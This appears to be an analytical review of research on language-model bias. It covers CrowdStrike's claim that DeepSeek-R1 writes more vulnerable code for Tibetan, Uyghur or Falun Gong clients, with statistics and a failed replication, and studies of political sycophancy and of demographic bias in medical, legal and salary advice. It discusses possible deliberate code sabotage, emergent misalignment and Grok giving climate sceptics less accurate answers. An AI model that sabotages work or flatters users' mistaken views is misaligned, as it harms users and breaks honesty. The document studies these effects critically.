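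For example, when the client was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote payment code that contained secret values in plain view and was not valid PHP, the language requested. Without that client, it wrote a secure version. In a follow-up, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community group but left out the login checks, so anybody could open the administrator's page. Every repetition of this request produced severe flaws, while a request for a football fan club website produced milder ones. CrowdStrike does not give the number of repetitions. The Uyghur prompt also combined several sensitive subjects, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

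CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about insecure code. That is a good reason to want data that outsiders can check, though it does not make the result wrong.

### How strong the Tibet result is

Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, from 50 tasks and five runs. The figure of 27.2 percent is exactly 68 out of 250, which suggests that it comes from a single version. If the 19 percent baseline also comes from 250 answers, a standard test for two independent shares gives

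$$z=\frac{0.272-0.190}{\sqrt{2\times0.231\times0.769/250}}\approx2.2$$

where 0.231 is the average of the two shares. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.03).

That would be reasonable evidence if CrowdStrike had planned only this comparison. But the study could compare 120 versions with the plain prompt, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.0004, and a gap would have to reach about 13 points to meet it. Even measuring the baseline more precisely, on 3,000 answers, would only lower p to about 0.002, which is still above the threshold.

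If no version had any effect and the true flaw rate was always 19 percent, the highest of 120 measured rates would still average about 25 or 26 percent. Uren wrote that the report "might be cherry-picking particularly egregious results", which is a fair suspicion because CrowdStrike did not publish the rates for Tibet with other clients. However, the Tibet figure was not the largest in the study, since the Islamic State figure is higher.

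The choice of baseline matters even more. According to the Washington Post's figures, industrial control systems were the riskiest type of request, with flaws in 22.8 percent of answers. This is exactly 57 out of 250, and it appears to be the rate when the prompt named no place or group. The reported increase then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{27.2-19.0}_{8.2}=\underbrace{27.2-22.8}_{\text{adding Tibet: }4.4}+\underbrace{22.8-19.0}_{\text{adding the control system: }3.8}$$

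Nearly half of the increase may therefore be unrelated to Tibet. The remaining 4.4 points could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.26).

These calculations do not account for both conditions using the same 50 tasks. Doing so could make the evidence stronger or weaker, and finding out which would require the results for each task.

**Pooling the versions.** CrowdStrike could have a much stronger result than the one it published. Its list has 25 entries for the client or setting and nine for the place or group, counting "none" in each. All combinations would make 225 versions, not 121. The total fits if the 13 named organisations appeared alone and the other 12 entries appeared with every place or group:

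$$13+12\times9=121$$

In that case, Tibet and the condition with no place or group each appeared in 12 versions and had 3,000 answers. Comparing the two would reduce the standard error from about 3.8 points to about 1.0, and each client would appear equally often in both groups of answers. A gap of 4.4 points would then be very hard to explain by chance.

Pooling increases the number of answers but not the number of tasks. If the true gap varied between tasks with a standard deviation of ten points, the estimated average gap across similar tasks would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. CrowdStrike may have pooled its data, since it says mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to "significantly less secure code". But it gives no pooled rates, p-values or statistical test. It also did not publish the full set of tasks, the results for each task and version, the judge's instructions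 or the score at which code counted as vulnerable.

**The judge.** One person scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the judge agreed about whether the code was vulnerable in 91 percent of them, or 77. CrowdStrike also reports an F1 score of 0.89. This score combines the flaws that a judge misses with its false alarms:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{flaws correctly flagged}}{2\times\text{flaws correctly flagged}+\text{mistakes}}$$

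With eight mistakes, the judge must have correctly flagged about 32 answers. Vulnerable code therefore made up at least 38 percent of the sample, twice R1's baseline rate. The sample probably included code from weaker models, so the judge's accuracy on R1's code could differ.

The 85 human scores also amount to less than one per version of the prompt. If the judge raised false alarms 10 percentage points more often for Tibet, that alone would produce the 8.2-point gap, and 85 scores are too few to rule this out. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge saw the system prompt. If it did, the client's name could have affected its scores directly.

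### What the refusals leave out

The evidence on refusals is much clearer. Western models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, while R1 refused 45 percent of the time. Even if that figure came from only 250 answers, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 39 to 51 percent. R1 often planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it was built into the model during training.

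So many refusals could bias the flaw rate for the code that R1 did write. For example, if 25 percent of the completed programs for Falun Gong had flaws, the rate could have been anywhere from 14 to 59 percent had R1 completed every program.

CrowdStrike probably left refusals out of the Islamic State figure too. No whole number of answers out of 250 gives 42.1 percent, but 40 out of 95 does, and 95 is close to the number that would remain after 61 percent were refused. If refusals were left out, the increase from 22.8 percent for an unnamed client has a p-value of about 0.0004, which is the strongest evidence among the published flaw rates. But the rate for all 250 requests could have been anywhere from 16 to 78 percent, so it could even have been lower than 22.8 percent. Western models also refuse to help the Islamic State, so this comparison provides little evidence about Chinese politics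 in particular.

The Tibet figure does not have this weakness. According to the Washington Post's report, the Islamic State and Falun Gong were the only regions or causes for which R1 flatly refused to work.

### An unsuccessful replication

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh tried to reproduce the result. They ran R1 on 20 tasks, five times each, under a control prompt and two prompts with political triggers. The triggers did not make the code detectably less secure.

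This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's claim because the experiment was small. The table shows the chance of detecting an increase from 19 to 27.2 percent, ignoring pairing and clustering.

| Test | Answers per condition | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Kroiz and Singh, threshold of 0.05 | 100 | 28% |
| CrowdStrike, one version, threshold of 0.05 | 250 | 59% |
| CrowdStrike, one version, corrected for 120 comparisons | 250 | 9% |
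| Enough for 80% power, threshold of 0.05 | 410 | 80% |
| Enough for 80% power, corrected for 120 comparisons | 1,000 | 80% |

If the effect were real and as large as reported, an experiment like Kroiz and Singh's would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. If each task were run five times and the gaps on the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the number of answers needed would rise from 410 to about 900.

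The judge also rated about 85 percent of R1's code as vulnerable in the control condition, which left little room for an increase. If a trigger multiplied the odds of a flaw by about 1.6, as in CrowdStrike's figures, the rate would rise only from 85 to 90 percent. A test with 100 answers per condition would have about a 19 percent chance of detecting that increase.

Kroiz and Singh suggest that their tasks may have been too difficult or their judge's instructions poor. They point out that they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method. They counted scores of 3 or more as vulnerable. If CrowdStrike used a higher cut-off, it would have found a lower baseline for the same code.

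A reader who examined the answers initially suspected a problem with the tasks or the scoring, but concluded that R1's code was insecure most of the time. One task asked for a function that looks up a user in a database by name. If the function pastes the name straight into its query, an attacker can insert their own commands. Tasks that invite such mistakes would naturally have a high baseline rate of insecure code.

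Kroiz and Singh also tried a separate yes-or-no scoring guide for each task and much stronger triggers. One trigger described a company that supplied control systems for water treatment and aimed to promote Falun Gong's ideology. Another called Falun Gong a terrorist group. None of these attempts reproduced the gap that CrowdStrike reported, which is some evidence against a large and robust effect. But even a measured gap of zero would have had a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±10 points, so the experiment could not rule out the reported gap.

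CrowdStrike says that R1 does not write insecure code every time a trigger appears and that the difference shows up in the long-term average. A small replication could therefore miss the difference, but CrowdStrike's single examples are weak evidence for it for the same reason.

### Possible causes

The evidence for a gap in security is uncertain, so any explanation is provisional. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify a cause, but it favours *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave in one narrow way makes it behave badly much more broadly. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to follow such rules might have taught it to associate names like Falun Gong with bad things, and the names might then trigger bad behaviour in general, including writing insecure code.

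The research that CrowdStrike cites found that training models on insecure code made them give malicious answers to unrelated questions. That makes CrowdStrike's explanation plausible, but the effect runs in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show that political training can make code insecure.

The Washington Post's report gives three other possible explanations: R1 might deliberately sabotage code under government directives, its training data might contain worse code from some regions, or it might infer that a rebellious region should get flawed code. A Slashdot reader suggested instead that mentioning any irrelevant group in the prompt, such as the crew of a Monty Python film, would distract the model.

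| Proposed cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | Check whether the programs work as well as whether they are secure | Programs still work but have more hidden flaws |
| Worse training data from some regions | Name places with little public code but no political sensitivity, such as Bhutan | A similar gap for those places |
| Inference about rebellious regions | Invent a region and describe it as rebellious or loyal | A gap only when it is rebellious |
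| Emergent misalignment | Train another open model on political answers but no code | Triggers make its code worse, while equally long training on neutral text has no such effect |
| Distraction | Name harmless clients, such as a chess club | A similar gap for harmless clients |

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. CrowdStrike's own payment example fits sabotage poorly, because users would notice code that doesn't run. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports that code for the United States was the most secure, which worse training data for other regions could explain. But R1's code for Taiwan was reportedly also somewhat worse, even though Taiwan has a large technology industry.

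Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant text alone can lower a model's scores, so distraction is a serious possibility. CrowdStrike's list includes ordinary companies and "based in the USA", which could serve as rough controls if CrowdStrike published their rates.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on R1's responses, and says it often showed more extreme biases. An auditor could run the same prompts on the original Llama. If only the version trained on R1's responses wrote worse code for Tibet, the difference would have come from those responses rather than Llama's original training text. That would make differences in the quality of code from different regions a less likely explanation, but it would not prove emergent misalignment.

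### The user's political views

CrowdStrike varied the client, while other researchers have varied what the model knows about the user's own politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 scripted conversations with six models and randomly chose the simulated users' views. The users discussed a topic over seven messages, then asked a question about it and twice pressed for a direct answer.

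Most of the topics, such as abortion, have no factually correct answer, but climate change does. Two judges scored the climate answers from 0 to 10, where 10 meant full agreement with the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by people. The table leaves out answers in which the model took no position.

| Average score on climate change | User strongly sceptical | User strongly accepts the evidence | Nothing known about the user |
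|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.82 | 9.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.97 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.47 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.78 | 8.35 | 9.64 |

Four of the six models gave climate sceptics practically the same answer as everyone else. Grok gave sceptics less accurate answers. Most of these answers attributed climate change to human activity but understated its severity, while 22 to 31 percent fully supported the sceptic's position.

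Grok also scored lower for users who accepted the evidence than it did with no information about the user. Their views can't easily explain that drop, so some of it may come from the longer conversation. The 1.57-point difference between the two groups is therefore a better estimate of the effect of the user's views than the 2.86-point drop from the baseline.

Only 52 to 58 percent of Gemma's answers to sceptics took a position, compared with at least 96 percent of its answers to other users. Its average of 9.47 does not show how often sceptics got no clear answer.

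On abortion, Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5 percent or less of its answers to every other group. The positions it took shifted towards the user's view, but when the refused answers are filled in with the most extreme possible values, the effect could have gone in either direction. Claude took too few positions for a useful comparison of accuracy, even if abortion had a correct answer.

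Timoneda's users revealed an opinion on the question they later asked, so Grok may simply have been agreeing with them. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied party labels and opinions separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, and Timoneda reports that they found the two affect answers through separate channels. An audit of party affiliation should therefore state the user's party without stating the answer the user expects.

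*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how labelling the user's politics changed the political lean of answers, not their accuracy. Calling the user a conservative Republican moved the answers of all six models more than calling them a progressive Democrat. The baseline may explain this asymmetry. With no label, the models inferred that the user preferred the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for users labelled as Democrats and 19 percent for users labelled as Republicans. Giving no label was therefore close to giving a Democratic one, so an auditor who compared each party only with that baseline would exaggerate the difference between the two labels' effects.

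In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), adding "I am a Republican" to a question about health care changed the order, emphasis and wording of the answer, but the content remained similar.

### Party, occupation and employer in stored memory

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, comes closer to testing whether a user's party affects the quality of information they receive. Six recent GPT and Claude models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the models used the same ten search results, one of which contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar added one memory about the user to each run and repeated each combination ten times, for 3,000 answers. The placebo memory, "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk", had no detectable effect on average.

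Identifying the user as a Republican shifted the first three cited sources to the right. The shift was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. The Democratic label produced a smaller shift to the left, which was clear only when compared with the placebo. Neither label detectably increased citations of the false article.

The effect was larger when the model had a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity. This memory raised citations of the false article by 6.3 percentage points on average. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited the article in 54 percent of answers, up from 24 percent. The three OpenAI models never cited it. The memory describes an attitude and a project, which could reasonably change the sources a user needs. A model can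 also cite a false article to correct it, so the citation rate does not directly measure accuracy.

Hagar also tested two occupations, college professor and real estate broker, because professors in the United States tend to be Democrats and brokers tend to be Republicans. Neither occupation had a statistically significant effect on the political balance of the sources. Both estimates leaned slightly left, so there was no sign that the models inferred a broker's likely politics from the job.

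No published study appears to show whether naming a user's employer (as opposed to their occupation) or government changes the accuracy of answers. Research on newer Chinese models has not filled this gap. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims critical of the Chinese government, such as that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. For ten of the models, the compliance rate was less than 10 percentage points lower than for harmless requests. The test measured compliance rather than quality, and the political subject was in the request itself rather than in the user's stated identity. PowerBench, by Martorell and colleagues, varied nationality but measured only refusals.

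CrowdStrike may already have useful data on employers. Its prompts included "for a government organization" and 13 named organisations, among them technology companies, a retailer, a drug company, two campaign groups and CrowdStrike itself. It published no results for any of them. With 250 answers each, a comparison with the plain prompt could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more, and correcting for testing 14 clients would raise that threshold. An auditor would also have to specify the security requirements in every task, because a model could reasonably assume that a government needs stricter ones than a shop.

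## Evidence on race and gender in medical, legal and salary advice

A young woman with sudden pain low in her abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. A man with the same pain would not normally have this condition, so the two should get different advice. But a broken thigh bone needs the same urgent treatment in either sex. Young and Matthews (2026) gave models this case, among others, in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

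### When a difference in advice is an error

As with the salary questions of Tonneau and colleagues, giving two users different advice is an error only if the prompt contains every legitimate reason for the answer. If a message about abdominal pain doesn't say whether the patient could be pregnant, a model can reasonably take the patient's sex into account. Researchers usually discard such medical cases. For example, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) removed cases of ovarian, cervical and prostate cancer before changing patients' genders.

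Some cases are harder to classify. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a study of children's emergency care, argues that race, language, insurance and housing should not change how urgent a case is judged to be unless they affect its severity or the available medical history. A nurse who cannot question the parents until an interpreter arrives has a good reason to be cautious, and the same reason might explain a model's cautious answer when the prompt includes "requires interpreter".

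Legal questions have to give the location because the law varies between states.

### Equal error rates, opposite errors

Even with suitable questions, a difference between groups does not show which group got the wrong advice, and two groups can get equally accurate advice that is not equally good. In this invented example, users ask whether to see a doctor.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
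| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users who need a doctor | 300 | 300 |
| Necessary visits missed | 10 | 90 |
| Unnecessary visits recommended | 90 | 10 |
| Total visits recommended | 380 | 220 |
| Correct advice | 90% | 90% |

The model over-treats group A and under-treats group B, sending 38 percent of A and 22 percent of B to a doctor when the right figure is 30 percent for both. An auditor who compared only accuracy would miss this, because accuracy is the same for both groups. Comparing recommendations would reveal the difference, but the auditor would also need an answer key to know the right figure.

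The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. If a missed visit is $w$ times as harmful as an unnecessary one, the total harm is

$$w\times\text{missed visits}+\text{unnecessary visits}$$

With $w=10$, the totals are 190 for A and 910 for B. They are equal only if $w=1$, which few doctors would accept. An audit of medical advice should therefore report the two error rates separately for each group.

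More care is not necessarily better care either. Suppose the model recommended 400 visits to a third group of the same size, and 160 of them were unnecessary. This group would get more visits than A, but the model would not recommend one to 60 of the 300 people who needed a doctor, six times as many as in A.

### Advice after a real conversation

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a user's earlier conversation changes the advice they get. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 models from PRISM, a collection that records each person's demographic details. They put each whole conversation before each of their own questions, as if the user had changed the subject.

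| Domain | Questions | Example | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 102 | Whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache | How often the model recommends seeking help |
| Legal | 100 | Whether a landlord in Seattle may raise the rent without notice | How often the answer favours the user |
| Government benefits | 100 | Whether a veteran's relative can get life insurance | How often the model calls the user eligible |
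| Politicised facts | 132 | Whether bans on assault weapons reduce mass shootings | How often the answer fits a liberal view |
| Salary | 100 | What a software engineer in Seattle should ask for | The figure in dollars |

The models were Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer, which is more precise than sampling a single answer.

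In some domains, more than half of the questions got significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. This share measures how often the researchers could detect a difference, not how large it was. Each question was tested in thousands of conversations, so even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. For the medical and legal domains, the researchers also chose the versions of each question that the model was least sure about. Any influence shows up most in those versions, so the rate would probably be lower for everyday questions.

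The average effects were small. The largest salary difference was just over $400, or 0.4 percent of a $100,000 salary. The researchers show the other effects in charts of log-odds, whose scales for race and gender reach roughly 0.05 for medical advice and 0.1 for politicised facts. A shift of $\beta$ in the log-odds changes a probability $p$ by about

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\le\frac{\beta}{4}$$

so these shifts amount to at most about 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points.

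On medical questions, both models tended to recommend seeking help more often to non-White users than to White users, except for users of mixed ethnicity, who got that advice less often. Qwen recommended it less often to non-binary users than to men. Both models recommended it less often to older users than to younger users with the same symptoms, whereas a cautious doctor would recommend it more often to older patients if age mattered.

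In Kearney's study, non-White users got lower salary figures than White users for the same job and qualifications, and Llama suggested higher figures to women than to men. Results for women varied in the name-based studies that Young and Matthews summarise: one found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names, while another found that models gave Black women the least advantageous advice. Tonneau and colleagues, who reused many of Kearney's questions, found that the direction of the difference often depended on the cue used to signal identity.

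On politicised factual questions, both models gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary users and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black users. Humans do cause climate change, so a shift in either direction on that question affects accuracy. The evidence on whether school vouchers improve results is disputed, so a more liberal answer there is not clearly more or less accurate.

The legal scores have a similar weakness, because an answer that favours the user can be wrong. Llama gave women and non-binary users answers that favoured them more often, but someone wrongly told that they may refuse an employer's demand could lose their job by refusing.

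Kearney and colleagues say they measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. Their benefits questions could be used to measure both, because each of the 50 benefits appears once with an eligible applicant and once with an ineligible one. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible. If this shift were equally large for eligible and ineligible applicants, overall accuracy would stay the same, but more eligible women would miss a benefit and fewer ineligible women would waste time applying. Scoring the two groups separately would make it possible to measure quality from the existing answers.

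### Whether identity or the conversation caused the difference

People from different groups also talk about different things, so Kearney and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusted for the type of conversation, that is, whether the person had been asked in PRISM to discuss values, something controversial or anything they liked. Depending on the comparison, they also adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity. When analysing single questions, they adjusted for differences between individual people and between the earlier models.

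These adjustments do not separate identity from topic or style. Of two people asked to discuss something controversial, one might choose abortion and the other football, and the regression would treat their conversations as the same type. The regression also did not include length, reading level, politeness or topic, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topic was generally the best predictor of a model's advice.

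Nearly all the Black participants in PRISM were from Africa, and the comparison by ethnicity did not adjust for region. The gap between Black and White users may therefore partly reflect regional differences, which makes it a poor guide to how the models treat Black Americans.

The two models' biases across identities were positively correlated for medical advice (0.68) and politicised facts (0.81). For legal questions the correlation was −0.52, meaning that groups favoured by one model tended to fare worse with the other. Kearney and colleagues suggest that patterns of bias may persist across models. However, both models received the same conversations, so similar responses to the topics would also produce the positive correlations.

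The study shows that real conversations from different groups led to slightly different average advice, which is useful to know whatever the cause. The paper's title attributes the differences to how people talk, but the experiment cannot separate that from what they talked about. Some participants may also have stated their identity outright.

### Labels on emergency cases

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) stated patients' identities explicitly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency cases, then made one unlabelled version of each and 23 versions with labels for race, gender, income, housing or sexuality. Nine other models answered four questions about each version, giving 432,000 answers. Because the labels describe the patient rather than the user, the results apply most directly to clinicians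 who use a model as an assistant.

The table gives some of the significant differences from the unlabelled cases.

| Label | Model | Question and scale | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhoused | GPT-4o | Needs a mental health assessment (0–1) | +0.84 |
| Bisexual | Qwen2 72B | Needs a mental health assessment (0–1) | +0.53 |
| Black | Llama 3.1 70B | Urgent (0–1) | +0.05 |
| High income | Qwen2 72B | Amount of further testing (0–3) | +0.22 |
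| Unhoused | Phi-3.5 mini | Level of treatment (0–3) | +0.23 |

The paper also expresses these changes as percentages, which are harder to interpret. For example, it gives GPT-4o's increase for unhoused patients as 73.3 percent. The paper explicitly describes the urgency figure as a change in score. If 0.84 is also a change in score, the share of patients recommended for assessment rose by 84 percentage points. In that case, the label would have determined the recommendation for most patients, regardless of why they came to hospital.

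Race had much less influence on urgency. Across all nine models, being Black, Native American, transgender or unhoused raised the urgency score by 1.5 to 1.8 points out of 100 (p = 0.02). A p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence when a study includes dozens of comparisons.

The study compared each model's answers with its own answer to the unlabelled case. Two physicians checked 200 of the cases for realism, but this version of the study did not score the models against physicians' answers, so a change from the unlabelled case is not automatically an error. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so a doctor might reasonably ask an extra question, though this hardly justifies an 84-point increase. Models recommended more scans for high-income patients, but this was not necessarily better care, because an unnecessary CT scan exposes the patient to radiation and can reveal harmless abnormalities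 that lead to further treatment.

A larger version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), it used 1,000 cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) notes that half of the cases were real. The study's results followed the same pattern, according to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The main differences remained after correction for multiple tests and had no basis in clinical reasoning or guidelines.

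Later work also suggests that housing status matters more than race. Young and Matthews describe an audit that used patients' later outcomes to judge changes in triage, the ranking of patients by urgency. Models made harmful changes in response to homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history, but not to race, language or insurance.

### Changing a patient's message

Gourabathina and colleagues altered health questions without changing the medical facts. Their main experiment used 61 questions from cancer patients and 147 from Reddit. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or "colourful", added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalisation. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered the questions. The smaller Llama model also sorted every reply, including its own, by whether the reply recommended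 managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral.

The correct answers came from clinicians' responses for 80 percent of the cancer questions and 60 percent of the Reddit ones. The table shows how much more often each change altered the advice than rerunning the original message did.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Newly and wrongly advised to manage at home |
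|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | +7.8 points | +5.1 points |
| Gender removed | +7.4 points | +3.3 points |
| Uncertain tone | +9.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Colourful tone | +12.9 points | +5.9 points |
| Typos | +7.0 points | +1.8 points |
| All lower case | +6.0 points | +4.6 points |

Subtracting the effect of a rerun is a strength of the study, but its figures are weak evidence of gender bias. Swapping gender did hardly more damage than typing in lower case. The swap also changed men to women and women to men, so an average over both directions cannot show that either sex gets worse advice. The study also did not control for harmless rewording, which Yang and colleagues later found could account for much of the effect of such edits.

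More patients who needed care were advised to stay at home, yet overall accuracy did not change, so enough other answers must have become correct to offset the new errors. Overall accuracy therefore did not show that the kind of mistake had changed.

Gourabathina and colleagues also found that, after most edits to the messages, models were more likely to wrongly advise against seeing a clinician when the patient was a woman. When the message contained extra spaces, models made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men. The women and men were different patients with different illnesses, so part of the gap may come from their cases. In a separate test, models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, and their accuracy fell by about 7 points after every kind of edit.

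### Comparing models with physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same first author, has a better answer key. Three physicians independently judged whether the patient in each original case could manage at home, needed a visit or needed a test, and the majority judgement became the answer. Physicians also judged edited versions of the cases, but none saw two versions of the same case. In all, ten physicians supplied 7,356 judgements.

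On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the answer key 91.7 percent of the time and individual physicians 90.5 percent. The physicians had an advantage because their own votes made up the key. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the patient's tone became colourful.

Because an edit might have accidentally changed something medically important, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over changes of gender and tone, accuracy rose by 0.8 points for the physicians but fell by 3.6 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 13.0 for Qwen2.5 32B. Explicit changes of gender generally reduced accuracy less than changes of tone in all three models. How a patient writes may therefore matter more than their stated gender, although a language model wrote the edits and real patients may write differently.

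The 2025 study emphasised that edits led models to withhold care, whereas this one found that models usually recommended too much care, often more so after an edit. These findings are compatible, because a model that becomes more erratic will miss more necessary visits and also recommend more unnecessary ones. The earlier study counted all changes in advice, but the only errors it reported separately were those that reduced care.

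### Newer models and products

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, come closest to ordinary use. They tested OpenAI's consumer health tool through its website in January 2026, two days after launch. Each message asked how urgently to seek care and included a self-description, such as "I'm a 36-year-old Black woman". There were 60 cases, each written in 16 versions, and three physicians had set the correct answers.

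Among urgent and emergency cases with a single correct answer, the tool recommended care that was too slow for 17.0 percent of messages from Black users and 14.3 percent of those from White users. The difference between women and men was the same size. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the uncertainty range for the racial difference runs from about −8 to +14 percentage points, so the results don't rule out a serious gap.

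In one case, when laboratory results were included, the tool underestimated a dangerous complication of diabetes in four of eight messages from Black users and one of eight from White users. With so few messages, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 28 percent of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues also stated the user's race only when the user was Black, so the "White" messages had no stated race.

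The errors that affected everyone were much larger. For 33 of 64 emergency messages, the tool advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital, and it recommended care in 65 percent of the cases that needed none. The emergency messages covered only two scenarios, though, and in a further test the tool missed none of 128 messages about four textbook emergencies such as stroke. More recent models also make both kinds of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that, on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7 percent of responses and too much in 5.3 percent. A demographic gap of a few percentage points would be large compared with error rates this low.

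Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open models on 352 children's emergency visits, adding one fact about the child's background at a time and telling the models to ignore such facts. Qwen2.5 7B still changed its urgency rating 16.0 percent of the time, but this rate fell to 5.3 percent after further training on emergency cases. Larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable. The researchers counted changes towards more and less urgent care separately, but they measured both from the model's own first answer, so some changes could have corrected a wrong rating.

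In the broadest recent test, Young and Matthews found almost no sign of racial or sex bias. They gave 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, cases of patients in pain, with race and sex indicated by either a label or a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole set. The few that remained significant after correction within a single model favoured Black patients, the reverse of the well-documented pattern among human doctors.

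The researchers could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale in ratings of pain severity. They were less certain about opioids, where differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible in the first of their two experiments, which used four open models.

Other audits report larger effects, but many do not subtract ordinary variation. In *EQUITRIAGE*, by the same two authors, swapping a patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of triage decisions, depending on the model. Young and Matthews cite other work in which clinical agents changed 2.5 to 23.7 percent of their decisions when the prompt stayed the same. The tasks and models differ, so one range can't be subtracted from the other, but the overlap shows why each study should also measure how often answers change when the prompt does not. FairMedQA, which they also cite, used questions with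 known correct answers and found accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 points between demographic groups across twelve models.

Young and Matthews did not define a correct dose, so their study measures whether models treat patients equally, not how well they treat them. The same White male patients got the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and its settings, so some of these models must be giving too much or too little pain relief to patients of every race.
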